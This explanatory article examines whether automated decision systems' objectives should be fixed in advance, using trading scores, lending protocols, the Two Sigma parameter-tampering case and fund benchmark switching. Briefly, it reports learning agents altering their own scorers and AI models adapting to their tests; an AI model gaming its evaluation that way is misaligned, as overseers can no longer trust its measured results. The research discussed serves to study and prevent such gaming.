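# Fixing an automated decision system's evaluation function and observation points in advance

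## What an automated decision system's objective is made of

An automated decision system is software that chooses or recommends actions by scoring the options against an objective. Examples include trading models and many of the programs that approve credit cards or manage loans. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can change its settings. Those settings usually include the objective, which defines what counts as a gain, how much risk is acceptable, and when and on what data the results are measured. An operator who can change the objective after seeing the results can make a bad decision look good, or move a loss onto someone else. People who build and oversee these systems disagree about whether to fix the objective in advance, leave it open, or fix only the rules for changing it.

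### The parts of a score

The evaluation function is the rule that turns outcomes into a score. It contains a gain function, which sets how much each outcome is worth, and a risk tolerance, which is how much uncertainty or loss the operator accepts for a given expected gain. It may also contain constraints, which are limits that no score can override.

Take a trading model that has to choose between two strategies and scores each one by

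S = mean return − (λ/2) × variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely returns vary around their mean. The coefficient of risk aversion, λ, is higher when risk tolerance is lower. *Risk and Risk-Aversion Part 1* (2025), a set of Tulane University course notes, gives the same formula with A in place of λ. It describes the formula as only one of many possible functions, chosen because it is mathematically convenient and the course textbook uses it.

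Strategy A has a mean return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. Strategy B has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 8%. With λ at 2, A scores 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.060 and B scores 0.06 − 0.0064, or about 0.054, so the model picks A. With λ at 4, the penalty doubles, so the same two strategies score 0.020 and about 0.047, and the model picks B.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
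| 1 | 0.080 | 0.057 | A |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.054 | A |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.050 | B |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.047 | B |
| 7 | −0.040 | 0.038 | B |

The ranking flips where the two scores are equal, at λ = 2 × (difference in means) ÷ (difference in variances). Here that is 0.08 ÷ 0.0336, or about 2.4. Whoever picks λ after the results are in therefore picks the winner. (This power has a limit. If one strategy had both the higher mean and the lower variance, it would win at every positive λ.)

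A late choice of λ would not look odd either. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, gathered 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies and corrected them for publication bias. The corrected mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The ranking of A and B flips at λ = 2.4, which is inside the finance range, so an operator could cite the literature to support a λ that makes either one win.

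The risk-aversion number has to be fixed together with its formula, because the same number can represent different degrees of risk aversion in different formulas. The fund-rating company Morningstar (2023) publishes the formula behind its star ratings and sets the risk parameter, gamma, at 2 to match a typical retail investor. The coefficient of risk aversion in that formula is gamma plus one, so a gamma of 2 corresponds to a λ of about 3, at which B wins. An operator who copied the 2 into the trading score as λ would get A instead.

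Defining the gain function also involves choices, such as whether "return" accounts for fees, taxes or the interest that the money could have earned in a safe account. Morningstar subtracts that interest, and until October 2016 it also adjusted its US and European ratings for sales charges. If strategy A needs borrowed money and B does not, a constraint against borrowing rules out A at every λ.

The last part of the objective is the observation point, which is the time at which somebody measures outcomes for scoring and the data source they read at that time. It can affect the result as much as λ does. Suppose A's figures come from ten yearly returns, starting with a 30% loss. If the record starts one year later, A's mean rises to 14.4%, its standard deviation falls to 15.7%, and its score at λ = 4 rises from 0.020 to 0.095. If B earned its usual 6% in the omitted year, its score only falls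 from 0.047 to 0.046, so A now beats B at the same λ at which it had lost.

Something similar happens in real fund ratings, though by rule rather than by choice. The market crash of March 2020 dropped out of Morningstar's three-year window at the end of March 2023. Morningstar explains that when an unusual month enters or leaves a window, a fund can gain or lose two or more stars at once.

The data source matters too. Lending protocols, which are programs on a blockchain that lend out depositors' money against collateral, need a price for that collateral. When the collateral is a stablecoin, a token that promises a fixed value, many protocols assume the promised price instead of reading the market price. This requires no price feed and prevents a moment of market noise from triggering a forced sale of a healthy borrower's collateral. But suppose a protocol lends 80 cents against each one-dollar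 coin and the coin's market price falls to 50 cents. Anyone can then buy a coin for 50 cents, borrow 80 cents against it and never repay, leaving the lenders with the coin. If the protocol had used the market price, it would have sold borrowers' collateral as the price fell, and the borrowers would have taken most of the loss, provided there were buyers in time. Li and Xu (2026), in *When the Peg Breaks*, studied 15 episodes in which lending markets kept pricing a fallen coin above the market. Lenders who had never held the coin bore 66% of the $686.8 million in losses, and borrowers bore 5%.

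### Steering and judging

An evaluation function guides the system's choices and gives people a way to judge the system. The trading model computes S from forecasts and takes the strategy with the higher score. At the end of the year, somebody computes S from measured returns and decides whether the model was worth using. The formula may be the same in both cases while the inputs differ, but an operator can also use a different formula for each. For example, a model can trade all year at λ = 2 and be judged at λ = 4.

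Morningstar's rating only measures performance and does not place trades. In *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, the economist William Sharpe describes the wider family of such measures, which subtract from return risk multiplied by an assumed risk aversion. He notes that they assume the investor's willingness to take risk equals the value used in the calculation. Someone has to choose that value, and the investor may not know about it.

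An ex post change is a change to the evaluation function or the observation points that someone makes after learning relevant results. When these serve only to judge the system's performance, the change alters the verdict but not the past trades or losses. A change to what drives the system's actions alters what it does next, and therefore who is exposed to the next loss. In a lending protocol, the same price reading plays both roles, since it triggers forced sales and determines what each party is worth.

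A system can learn without changing its objective. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) notes that some machine-learning systems update their decision rule after every decision. A trading model that revises its forecasts each night behaves differently each morning, but its objective is unchanged as long as it still maximises the same S with the same λ.

### Who makes the change

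The operator is the obvious party who could change the system's objective. An employee with access to the settings can also change it without the operator's knowledge, as happened at the hedge fund Two Sigma. The system itself might also change it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found in *RewardHackingAgents* that learning agents able to write to their own scorer sometimes alter it, and that locking the scorer prevents this.

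Many blockchain protocols leave the decision to a vote. Holders of AAVE, the token of the large lending protocol Aave, vote on the protocol's settings through the Aave DAO. In February 2025, *Update AAVE LTV and Liquidation Threshold Percentages* (Leritu, 2025) proposed letting borrowers draw loans worth 71% of their AAVE collateral instead of 66%, and delaying forced sale until the debt reached 78% of the collateral's value instead of 73%. The stated reason was the token's recent growth in liquidity and market value. The vote succeeded, and a follow-up Aave DAO proposal used the smaller figures of 69% and 76%. Under either version, borrowers can borrow more against the same collateral, and lenders have less protection if its value falls. Either version changes a constraint in response to results, and the people voting on it may themselves be borrowers or lenders.

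A vote can also take place during a loss. In March 2025 a trader on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based derivatives exchange, bet $8 million against a small coin called JELLYJELLY and then drove its price up, which left the exchange's communal vault holding the losing position. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reports that the vault's paper losses passed $10 million. Hyperliquid's validators, the parties that confirm its transactions, then voted to close the market and settle every position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had entered. The vault finished with a profit of about $700,000. Five validators belonging to the exchange's foundation held more than half of the voting stake.

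### Good reasons, bad reasons, and who gets to know

A change made after the fact to an evaluation function or its observation points can be opportunistic or corrective. It is opportunistic when the person making it picks the new setting for its effect on results already known, such as improving a score or shifting a loss to someone else. It is corrective when it fixes an error or adapts to new conditions. A rough test is to ask whether the same person would have made the same change if the results had gone the other way.

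Mutual funds offer the clearest evidence of opportunism, though their managers are people, not automated systems. US funds must compare their returns with a market index, but they may change the index and apply the new one to past years. For *Moving the Goalposts*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected these benchmarks by hand from prospectuses. They report in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed benchmark at least once between 2006 and 2018. The indexes that funds added had ten-year returns 4.81 percentage points lower than those of the indexes they already used, and lower past returns than every comparison group the researchers built. Funds with poor records and high fees switched more often. Over the next five years, funds that switched attracted $70 million more from investors than funds that kept their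 benchmarks.

The pattern across the thousand funds in that sample reveals manipulation. No single swap proves it, since a fund that has really changed its strategy should change its index. Mullally and Rossi would therefore allow corrective changes for future returns, and only require funds to compare past returns with the index they cited when they earned those returns.

Aave is a cleaner example of a correction. After an incident on 18 April 2026 involving the token rsETH, the protocol ran on emergency interest-rate settings. Aave DAO's *Risk Stewards* (2026), a post from May, proposed ending them once holders could redeem rsETH again. On Aave's main market, it restored the exact values in force just before the incident, which left little room to pick flattering ones.

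Hyperliquid's settlement fits neither description neatly. Stopping a manipulated market is a repair, but after the price had moved, the validators also chose a settlement price that turned their own vault's loss into a gain. The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to compensate JellyJelly traders and strengthen risk protocols* reports that the exchange then promised traders, except those with flagged addresses, settlement at a price favourable to them. It also said that validators would in future vote on-chain to delist assets that fell below certain thresholds.

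The other distinction is between hidden and announced changes, and either kind can be corrective or opportunistic. Hyperliquid acted publicly. Changes to fund benchmarks fall in between, because a fund must disclose its old index for one year but can then stop mentioning it. Morningstar keeps a dated list of changes to its method going back to 1985. An announcement lets outsiders object and recompute the score under the old rule, but it does not make an opportunistic change corrective.

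The problem with hidden changes is mostly a lack of evidence. According to a Manifund funding page for a project that timestamps pass marks for AI tests, a tester who reports that a model "passed at 85%" usually can't show that the 85% was set before the run, because the threshold and the result are in the same document. The page adds that most of the time nobody cheated. The project has since moved its own deadline for proving its worth from December 2026 to February 2027 and widened the criterion. It posted a correction saying so, which lets readers see the change and judge it for themselves.

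### The sealed envelope

One old answer is preregistration, used in medical trials, which means recording the measure, the threshold and the analysis with a third party before results exist. A cryptographic commitment does a similar job without requiring anyone to guard or even see the record. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document in a safe place. The operator writes down the formula, the λ and the observation points, seals the document before the first trade, and opens it when the year is over. Nobody else can read the contents early, which cryptographers call hiding, and the operator cannot change them, which they call binding. In the digital version, the operator publishes a short value computed from the document, and anyone can later check the document against that value. An operator who never wants to reveal the document can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example,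 that the sealed rule produced a particular decision, without revealing anything else.

Sealing λ in an envelope does not ensure that it was chosen well. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about rules in general, which can be applied consistently and still be bad policy. The tool therefore does not settle how much an operator ought to seal, and there are three positions on that question. The first is that the operator should fix the whole evaluation function and every observation point before results exist, and stand by them. The second is that the operator should stay free to revise both, because nobody can foresee every mistake or every change in the world. The third is that the operator should fix only the rules of revision, so that each change is a pre-specified adaptation with a trigger, size and procedure set in advance. For example, one Aave DAO proposal would cap any single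 change to the loan-to-value limit at half a percentage point, with a minimum delay of three days.

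## The case for fixing the objective in advance

Advocates of fixing the whole evaluation function before any results exist have to explain why an operator shouldn't change it later for a good reason. Part of their answer comes from economics and applies even to an operator with no selfish motive.

### Time inconsistency

Before a medicine is invented, a government's best policy is to promise its inventor a patent. Once the medicine exists, the patent mainly keeps its price high, so a government that cares about patients would do better to cancel it and let every factory make the drug, even though its aims have not changed. Inventors expect this, so few will spend ten years on research unless something holds the government to its promise.

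Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), whose examples include patents and a flood plain where nobody should build. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect the houses with dams and levees. People who expect that response build, and the government pays for dams that would otherwise have been unnecessary. A ban on building, or a credible refusal to build dams, would have avoided the cost. The Nobel Prize committee's summary of the paper (2004) lists tax rates and monetary policy instruments as other cases.

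The argument has a short mathematical form. Let p be the policy that the decider will apply later, x what people do now because they expect p, and W the total benefit to everyone, which depends on both. People respond to the policy they expect, so x = X(p). Before anyone has acted, the best p satisfies

W_p + W_x · X′(p) = 0

Here W_p is the direct effect of a small change in the policy, W_x is the effect of a small change in people's behaviour, and X′(p) is how strongly the expected policy changes that behaviour. Once people have acted, x can no longer move, and the best p satisfies only

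W_p = 0

The missing term is the value of the behaviour that the promise encouraged. The two answers agree only if that term is zero, either because nobody was acting on the promise or because it made no difference to W how they acted. (Kydland and Prescott's own version has two periods, with a policy and a set of private decisions in each, but it turns on the same missing term.)

The problem does not depend on greed. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the 1977 result was surprising because the problem appears even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

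An automated system can have the same problem. Suppose a lending protocol has a rule to sell a borrower's collateral as soon as the debt reaches 80% of the collateral's value. Borrowers who expect the rule to be enforced keep their debts well below the limit, so nobody reaches it when the market crashes. Borrowers who expect leniency borrow right up to the limit, because each of them gains a little by it. If the market then crashes, selling everyone's collateral at once would push prices down further and cost users a total of $10 million. Suspending the rule and letting some loans go bad would cost them $6 million, so an operator who cares about total losses suspends it. Borrowers can predict this, so they borrow up to the limit, and users lose $6 million in a crash that could have cost them nothing.

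If borrowers knew the operator could not suspend the rule, they would stay cautious. The economic case for fixing an objective in advance is that the operator makes the promise believable by giving up the option of breaking it. But if some borrowers misjudge the danger anyway, the users have to take the $10 million loss. Whether the commitment is still worthwhile depends on how often such surprises happen, and economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

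Hyperliquid's validators gave in to this temptation when they rescued the exchange's vault by choosing a settlement price after the fact. Anyone who traded there afterwards had to allow for the chance that they would do it again. But the argument doesn't apply where nobody acts on the promise. A trader who runs a model with their own money and shows nobody the results can change λ every morning without letting anyone down, though they may well fool themselves.

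### One rule for everyone

A loan applicant has an interest in the bank treating them by the same rule as everyone else, even though they may never have relied on a promise about how it decides. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. They argue that an authority should be able to prove to outsiders that it did so.

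Suppose a bank's system approves any applicant whose predicted chance of default is below 5%. On Monday it approves someone at 4.5%. That evening a manager lowers the threshold to 4% after seeing a bad month of repayments, and on Tuesday the system rejects another applicant at 4.5%. Both decisions were correct under the threshold in force at the time. Neither applicant can tell that the threshold changed, let alone whether the manager changed it because of the repayments or because of who was next in the queue. If managers can set the threshold after reading an applicant's file, the rule doesn't constrain their decisions.

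Kroll and colleagues think publishing the bank's system would be a poor remedy, though much of the legal writing on the subject had asked for it. Most people can't read source code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Machine learning makes this harder because the code contains only the learning method, while the rule that decides cases is learned from the data. Full publication could also help tax cheats avoid an audit, give away a lender's trade secrets, or expose other applicants' private finances.

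The most telling objection Kroll and colleagues raise is that publishing a rule does not show people whether it was followed. A taxpayer facing an audit may know the published rule and still wonder whether the tax office used it or an official picked them on a whim. A random draw makes this suspicion even harder to dispel, because a fair draw and a rigged one can produce the same letter. As a worked example, they redesign the US State Department's diversity visa lottery so that the department could demonstrate a fair draw without disclosing applicants' data.

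They propose instead that the authority declare its procedure and purpose before using the system, so that an overseer can later verify that the decisions match the declaration. They stress that engineers have to build this in from the beginning, because the tools available during design are much stronger than any that can be added afterwards.

Procedural regularity supports fixing the objective in advance because a check of this kind needs a fixed rule to check against. But it does not require the objective to stay fixed permanently. A bank could announce a new threshold on the first of each month and keep it until the next. Applicants in March and April would face different rules, but the bank would treat everyone within a month alike, and each applicant could confirm which rule applied to them. Procedural regularity forbids the bank from changing a rule while applying it, or choosing one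 after learning whom it will affect.

### Two Sigma

The best-documented case of secret changes to a live system's settings happened at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund that manages more than $60 billion. The firm combines predictions from many forecasting models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, described what went wrong in a January 2025 order.

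Two Sigma reviewed and approved each model before using it and kept the approved code in a locked file. But the code read its parameters, the numbers that control the model's behavior, from a separate database that many employees could write to. Anyone with access could change how a model behaved without changing its approved code. Staff pointed out the weakness in 2019. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), which reprints a Bloomberg story, the SEC said the firm took four years to deal with it.

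Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller at Two Sigma changed parameters in fourteen live models. These parameters controlled decorrelation, the step that removes from a new model's forecast whatever the firm's other models already predict. A new model is only worth having if it adds something, and Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reports that the firm required new models to make unique predictions that complemented the existing ones.

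As a simplified example, suppose the existing models predict that a share will rise by 1.8%, and a new model's raw forecast is 2.0%. With full decorrelation, the new model subtracts the 1.8% and reports 0.2%, its own contribution. With the parameter at exactly zero, where the modeller often set it, the new model subtracts nothing and reports 2.0%. A firm that adds its models' forecasts together then counts the 1.8% twice and buys far more of the share than it meant to.

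The SEC later sued him. According to its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the altered models more or less replicated the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while the firm believed they were original. As a result, the firm traded for clients in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had never intended.

Some funds gained over $400 million from the changes and others lost about $165 million. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the gains included funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest. The changes made money across all the funds combined, so anyone who judged the models by total profit would have seen nothing wrong. Stempel reports that employees discovered the problem in 2023 when they noticed that these models' forecasts were more correlated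 with other models' forecasts than they should have been, which the approved parameters were meant to prevent.

In 2022 the firm tried to tighten its controls by adding a ticket system meant to record each parameter change for review. This did not stop the modeller, because nobody reviewed the tickets.

According to the authorities, Jian Wu made the changes to increase his pay. Two Sigma rewarded modellers for alpha, which here means profit that a model's forecasts add beyond what the firm's other models already capture. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* quotes the SEC's complaint that the changes led the firm to believe Wu's models were producing substantially more alpha than they were. The firm therefore used the models more. In a court filing, Wu gave his pay as $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021. The authorities put it at $23.5 million for 2022,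 the first full year of the changes. In the previous section's terms, decorrelation was a constraint on each model. Wu could switch it off without anyone's permission, and his bonus depended on a measurement that assumed it still held.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), also alleges that Wu secretly tested his models on data sets that misrepresented how they would perform after release, which amounts to tampering with an observation point. It further alleges that after the firm found him out, he made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

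Two Sigma settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $90 million in civil penalties and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. It fired Wu in 2024 and cancelled $8 million of his performance grants. Stempel reports that it had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses at the time of the charges.

Wu denies responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 petition, he blamed what he called the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. A federal grand jury indicted him for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors, who announced the indictment on 11 September 2025, called him a fugitive. Two weeks after the announcement, West Side Spirit reported that his whereabouts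 were unknown and that the government wanted to seize his Manhattan apartment. As of early December 2026, no arrest, plea or trial has been publicly reported, and he is presumed innocent.

Supporters of fixing the objective emphasise how ordinary the gap at Two Sigma was. The firm had an approval process and locked its code, but it left unlocked a few parameters that determined what the system did. If it had sealed the approved parameters together with the code and compared the live values with them every night, it would have caught the first change in November 2021, whatever the reason for it. Wu's defence, if true, strengthens their case, because it would mean that unapproved changes were routine.

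The Two Sigma case is strong evidence against letting employees change settings without review, but it is less useful for deciding whether an objective should be fixed or may be changed openly. No side in this debate defends secret changes to approved settings, and Two Sigma could have prevented the damage by requiring a second person to review each change, while leaving every parameter open to revision.

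### How common are self-serving changes?

The case of one modeller at one firm also can't show how often this happens. People who want to keep objectives open to revision argue that most changes are honest corrections, and that banning all changes punishes the careful majority because of a few cheats. Researchers can test this argument, because honest corrections should make some past results look better and others look worse. Three bodies of research are relevant, though none directly concerns automated systems.

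Mutual funds provide the largest sample. Mullally and Rossi found that when funds changed their benchmarks, they tended to choose indexes that made their performance look better. According to ThinkAdvisor (2022), funds changed a benchmark in 6.85% of the fund-years in the sample, or about one fund in fifteen each year, and the median fund among those that made any change did so twice.

A change of strategy is probably not the usual reason for adding an index, because most of the new indexes did not resemble what the funds then held. ThinkAdvisor reports that added indexes had five-year returns 5.56 percentage points lower than those of the index that best matched the fund's strategy. According to *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance* (Swedroe, 2022), which draws on a 2021 draft of the study, the new index in 454 of 766 additions (59%) belonged to a different investment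 style from the one that fitted the fund best. In those cases, the chosen style had trailed the best-fitting one by 6.51 percentage points over five years and 8.83 over ten.

Funds also dropped indexes that had done well. In the draft's figures, the indexes they removed had returned 7.08 points more over ten years than the ones they kept. Mullally and Rossi found that these funds went on underperforming their peers, which one would not expect if the old benchmarks had simply been unfair to the funds.

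This is about as strong as evidence of motive can be without access to managers' emails, but it doesn't rule out innocent explanations. In 41% of the additions in the draft, the new index did fit the fund's style, and many of those changes may have been sincere, although the researchers also found funds choosing low-return indexes within a given style. Some of the mismatches could come from a preference for well-known index names.

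Fixing a fund's benchmark in advance stops the manager from choosing it with hindsight, but not from choosing an index that the manager knows from the beginning will be easy to beat. Swedroe describes a second study, by Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Riley, which compared each fund's stated benchmark with the index closest to its actual holdings. Funds with a large mismatch beat the stated benchmark by 0.17 points a year on average and trailed the closest index by 1.26. A fund can get that result without ever changing its benchmark, if it picks an easy index on its first day.

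In clinical trials, researchers are supposed to fix their measure of success in advance by preregistering outcomes, such as deaths within a year, but they often report different ones at the end. This is called outcome switching, and it makes a useless treatment more likely to pass by chance. Such a treatment has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test on any one outcome. If the researchers can choose among six independent outcomes afterwards, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

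The COMPare project, led by the physician Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over several weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the outcomes in the published report with those in the protocol written before the trial, or with the public registry entry if no such protocol was available. On average, the reports correctly gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added more than five undeclared new outcomes per trial. In 58 trials, the team found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about. The journals published 23 of those letters.

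This is much weaker evidence about motive than the fund study, because COMPare counted discrepancies without testing whether the added outcomes were more flattering than the missing ones. Some editors also objected to the method. Those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, replied that registry entries are often incomplete and that they had looked at protocols which COMPare's method excluded. A trial could therefore look like a case of switching when the researchers had followed a fuller plan. Even so, in most of these trials, a doctor who compared the plan on record with the published results would have found unexplained differences.

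The most recent study again concerns written documents, in this case the safety frameworks that the leading AI developers publish. In these frameworks, the companies state how much risk they will tolerate, how they will test whether a model is dangerous, and what they will do if it is. The frameworks are not objectives that a running system uses to score its options, so the study is evidence about how organisations treat their own published standards.

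In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what triggered it, what they would disclose or what followed from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change.

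Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts entirely omitted 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134, they mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed but not how it had changed. Together, these two groups of silent changes made up 64% of the total. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

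The direction of the changes matters most in judging whether they were honest corrections. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the stricter count, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The new version dropped the doubling and the dates, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

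Zhu's results warrant caution. The 64% figure depends on how finely a document is divided into commitments, and it fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections. The coders who checked Zhu's work were all language models. When they classified changes as announced, partly announced or silent, two of them had agreement with Zhu below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, though they agreed much better on whether a change had gone entirely unmentioned. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions and was reversed in Anthropic's first.

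Zhu declines to infer intent. The people who write a changelog may describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and lose track of the details. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. Zhu thinks this imbalance fits better with research on organisations that display one set of standards to outsiders and work by another. Staff could also be writing about the new safeguards because they are proud of them. A weakening may be a sound correction if the earlier commitment proved unworkable.

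The prediction of the honest-correction reply therefore fails for the funds and looks doubtful for the AI developers, and COMPare did not test it. Supporters of fixing the objective would add that their case doesn't depend on most changes being dishonest. An outsider who sees a single change usually can't tell whether it is honest, and after enough changes that make the operator look better, will discount the honest ones too. An operator who fixed the objective beforehand doesn't have to persuade anybody of their good faith.

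The researchers themselves, though, ask for surprisingly little. Mullally and Rossi would let funds change benchmarks for the future. The reporting guidelines that COMPare used as its standard allow researchers to change an outcome during a trial if they disclose and explain the change. Zhu wants companies to list each material change and its direction. All of these remedies let people revise the standard. They protect only the record of what it was when the results came in.

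## The case for leaving the objective open to revision

Fixing an objective in advance helps only if the objective is good and stays good. Supporters of open revision doubt that anyone can write such an objective, and they think promising never to change a bad one makes things worse.

### An objective nobody can finish writing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the most general version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and then make the machine as good as possible at achieving it. Russell thinks this method is wrong in principle, because designers will always leave out something they care about. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, because nobody told it to preserve the oxygen.

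A better optimiser makes the problem worse. The trading score S from the first section doesn't measure how quickly a fund could sell its holdings. Assets that are hard to sell often have higher returns, and because they rarely trade, their recorded prices barely move and their variance looks low. A weak model might buy a few by chance, but a strong one would fill the portfolio with them. The operator would discover the omission when clients asked for their money back, but if it had promised never to change the formula, the model would keep buying these assets.

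Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and that treat a stated objective as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out one consequence in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine is considering an action worth U to the person it works for. The person knows U, and the machine doesn't. The machine has three options, with these expected values:

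- act at once: E[U]
- switch itself off: 0
- propose the action and let the person stop it: E[max(U, 0)]

Asking a person before acting is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing, because the person stops the action whenever its value to them is negative. For example, suppose a trade has a 60% chance of being worth $10 million to a client and a 40% chance of costing the client $8 million, and the client has information the model lacks about which will happen. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = $2.8 million on average. Asking first is worth $6 million on average, because the client blocks the bad trades. But a model that assigns no chance to its objective being wrong gains nothing by asking.

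The result depends on the judgment and motives of whoever controls the switch. If the client makes the wrong call with probability q, asking is worth 6 − 9.2q, which drops below 2.8 once q passes about 35%. The argument also holds only if the person at the switch wants what the client wants. Operators who block trades that are good for clients but bad for their own bonus give the machine misleading evidence. In Russell's scheme, the machine's ultimate goal of serving people's preferences never changes, and only its estimate of those preferences stays open to revision. He does not propose that operators should rewrite objectives whenever they like.

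Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, reach a similar view from law and economics. They compare the reward that designers specify for a machine to a contract between people. Ideally, the reward would be a complete contingent contract, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) defines as one that specifies the reward for all possible actions and states of the world. Real contracts never come close, but they still work because courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps. In a standard illustration, a robot earns its reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, but the robot knocks it over because it has only the reward to go by. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want research on machines that can fill the gaps in their reward from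 the same outside sources the worker uses.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in the case for open revision. Economists who study incomplete contracts use the term "residual control" for the power to decide cases that a contract doesn't cover. Whoever holds this power can take advantage of a partner who has already invested and can't easily leave, much as a government can cancel a patent once the medicine exists. So contracts being incomplete is a good reason to let somebody fill the gaps, but not to let one of the parties do it. It is a weaker reason to override a term already in the contract.

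### Measures that wear out

An objective that works well at first can become less useful as the people and machines it applies to learn how it works. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), apply this observation, usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart, to the oversight of AI. One of their examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. They argue that training can adapt an AI model to its tests without anyone intending it.

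On this view, fixing a measure for years gives everyone more time to learn to game it. Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to revise their instruments as they use them. A regulator checking a credit-scoring system for bias, for instance, would also look for stand-ins, such as zip codes or shopping habits, that let the model pass the audit. Gasser and colleagues would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date and use several evaluators with different incentives.

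Advocates of revision have good evidence that fixed tests become less informative over time. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data had accidentally included several standard benchmarks, so a high score on them might reflect only familiarity with the questions. But if the test changes between two models, nobody can tell from the scores whether the second model is better or the test is easier. An evaluator can find out by running both tests on both models for a while, but that requires keeping the old test.

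Lending protocols have a similar problem with rules that anyone can read. Chitra (2023), whose company Gauntlet advises such protocols on their settings, points out that an attacker can simulate a public, deterministic rule until they find a way to exploit it. He says that the automatic adjustment mechanism of the protocol Fraxlend at times led borrowers to overload their positions in 2023, while the price of the token CRV was falling. He would keep part of the process for choosing settings private.

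Chitra acknowledges that privacy makes it harder for outsiders to tell a good change from a self-serving one. Gauntlet's simulations need too much computing power to run on a blockchain. Its models also change constantly, so a sceptic would have to verify both the recommended setting and the decision to refit the model. Chitra hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually help. For now, his clients have to rely on the judgement of Gauntlet, which sells the adjustments.

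### Liquity and Aave

Liquity is a lending protocol that nobody, including its developers, can alter. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2021. Borrowers lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, worth at least 110% of their debt, and receive the dollar stablecoin LUSD. They pay a one-off fee, normally 0.5%, and no interest.

That design was reasonable when the US Federal Reserve's interest rate was close to zero. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Fed raised its rate to between 5.25% and 5.5%. In August 2023 MakerDAO, which issues the rival stablecoin DAI, briefly paid holders up to 8%. Anyone could borrow LUSD without interest, sell it, and buy something that paid 5% or more. The selling pushed LUSD below a dollar.

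Liquity counters a low LUSD price through redemption, which lets any holder exchange one LUSD for a dollar's worth of ether, less a fee of at least 0.5%. When LUSD trades at 98 cents, a trader can buy 1,000 for $980, redeem them for $995 of ether after the minimum fee, and keep $15. The ether comes from the borrower with the least collateral relative to their debt, and the protocol cancels the same amount of that debt. The borrower doesn't lose money at that moment, but loses ether they had taken out the loan to keep. To avoid this, borrowers had to put up far more than the 110% minimum collateral, which made an interest-free loan much less attractive.

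A protocol with adjustable settings could have charged interest, but Liquity's developers had no way to add it. Aave launched its own stablecoin, GHO, in July 2023 at a borrowing rate of 1.5%. GHO also fell below a dollar, and the Aave DAO raised the rate in several steps. By early 2024 the coin was trading close to a dollar again, though the DAO had also taken other measures to support the price, so the recovery can't be attributed to the rate increases alone.

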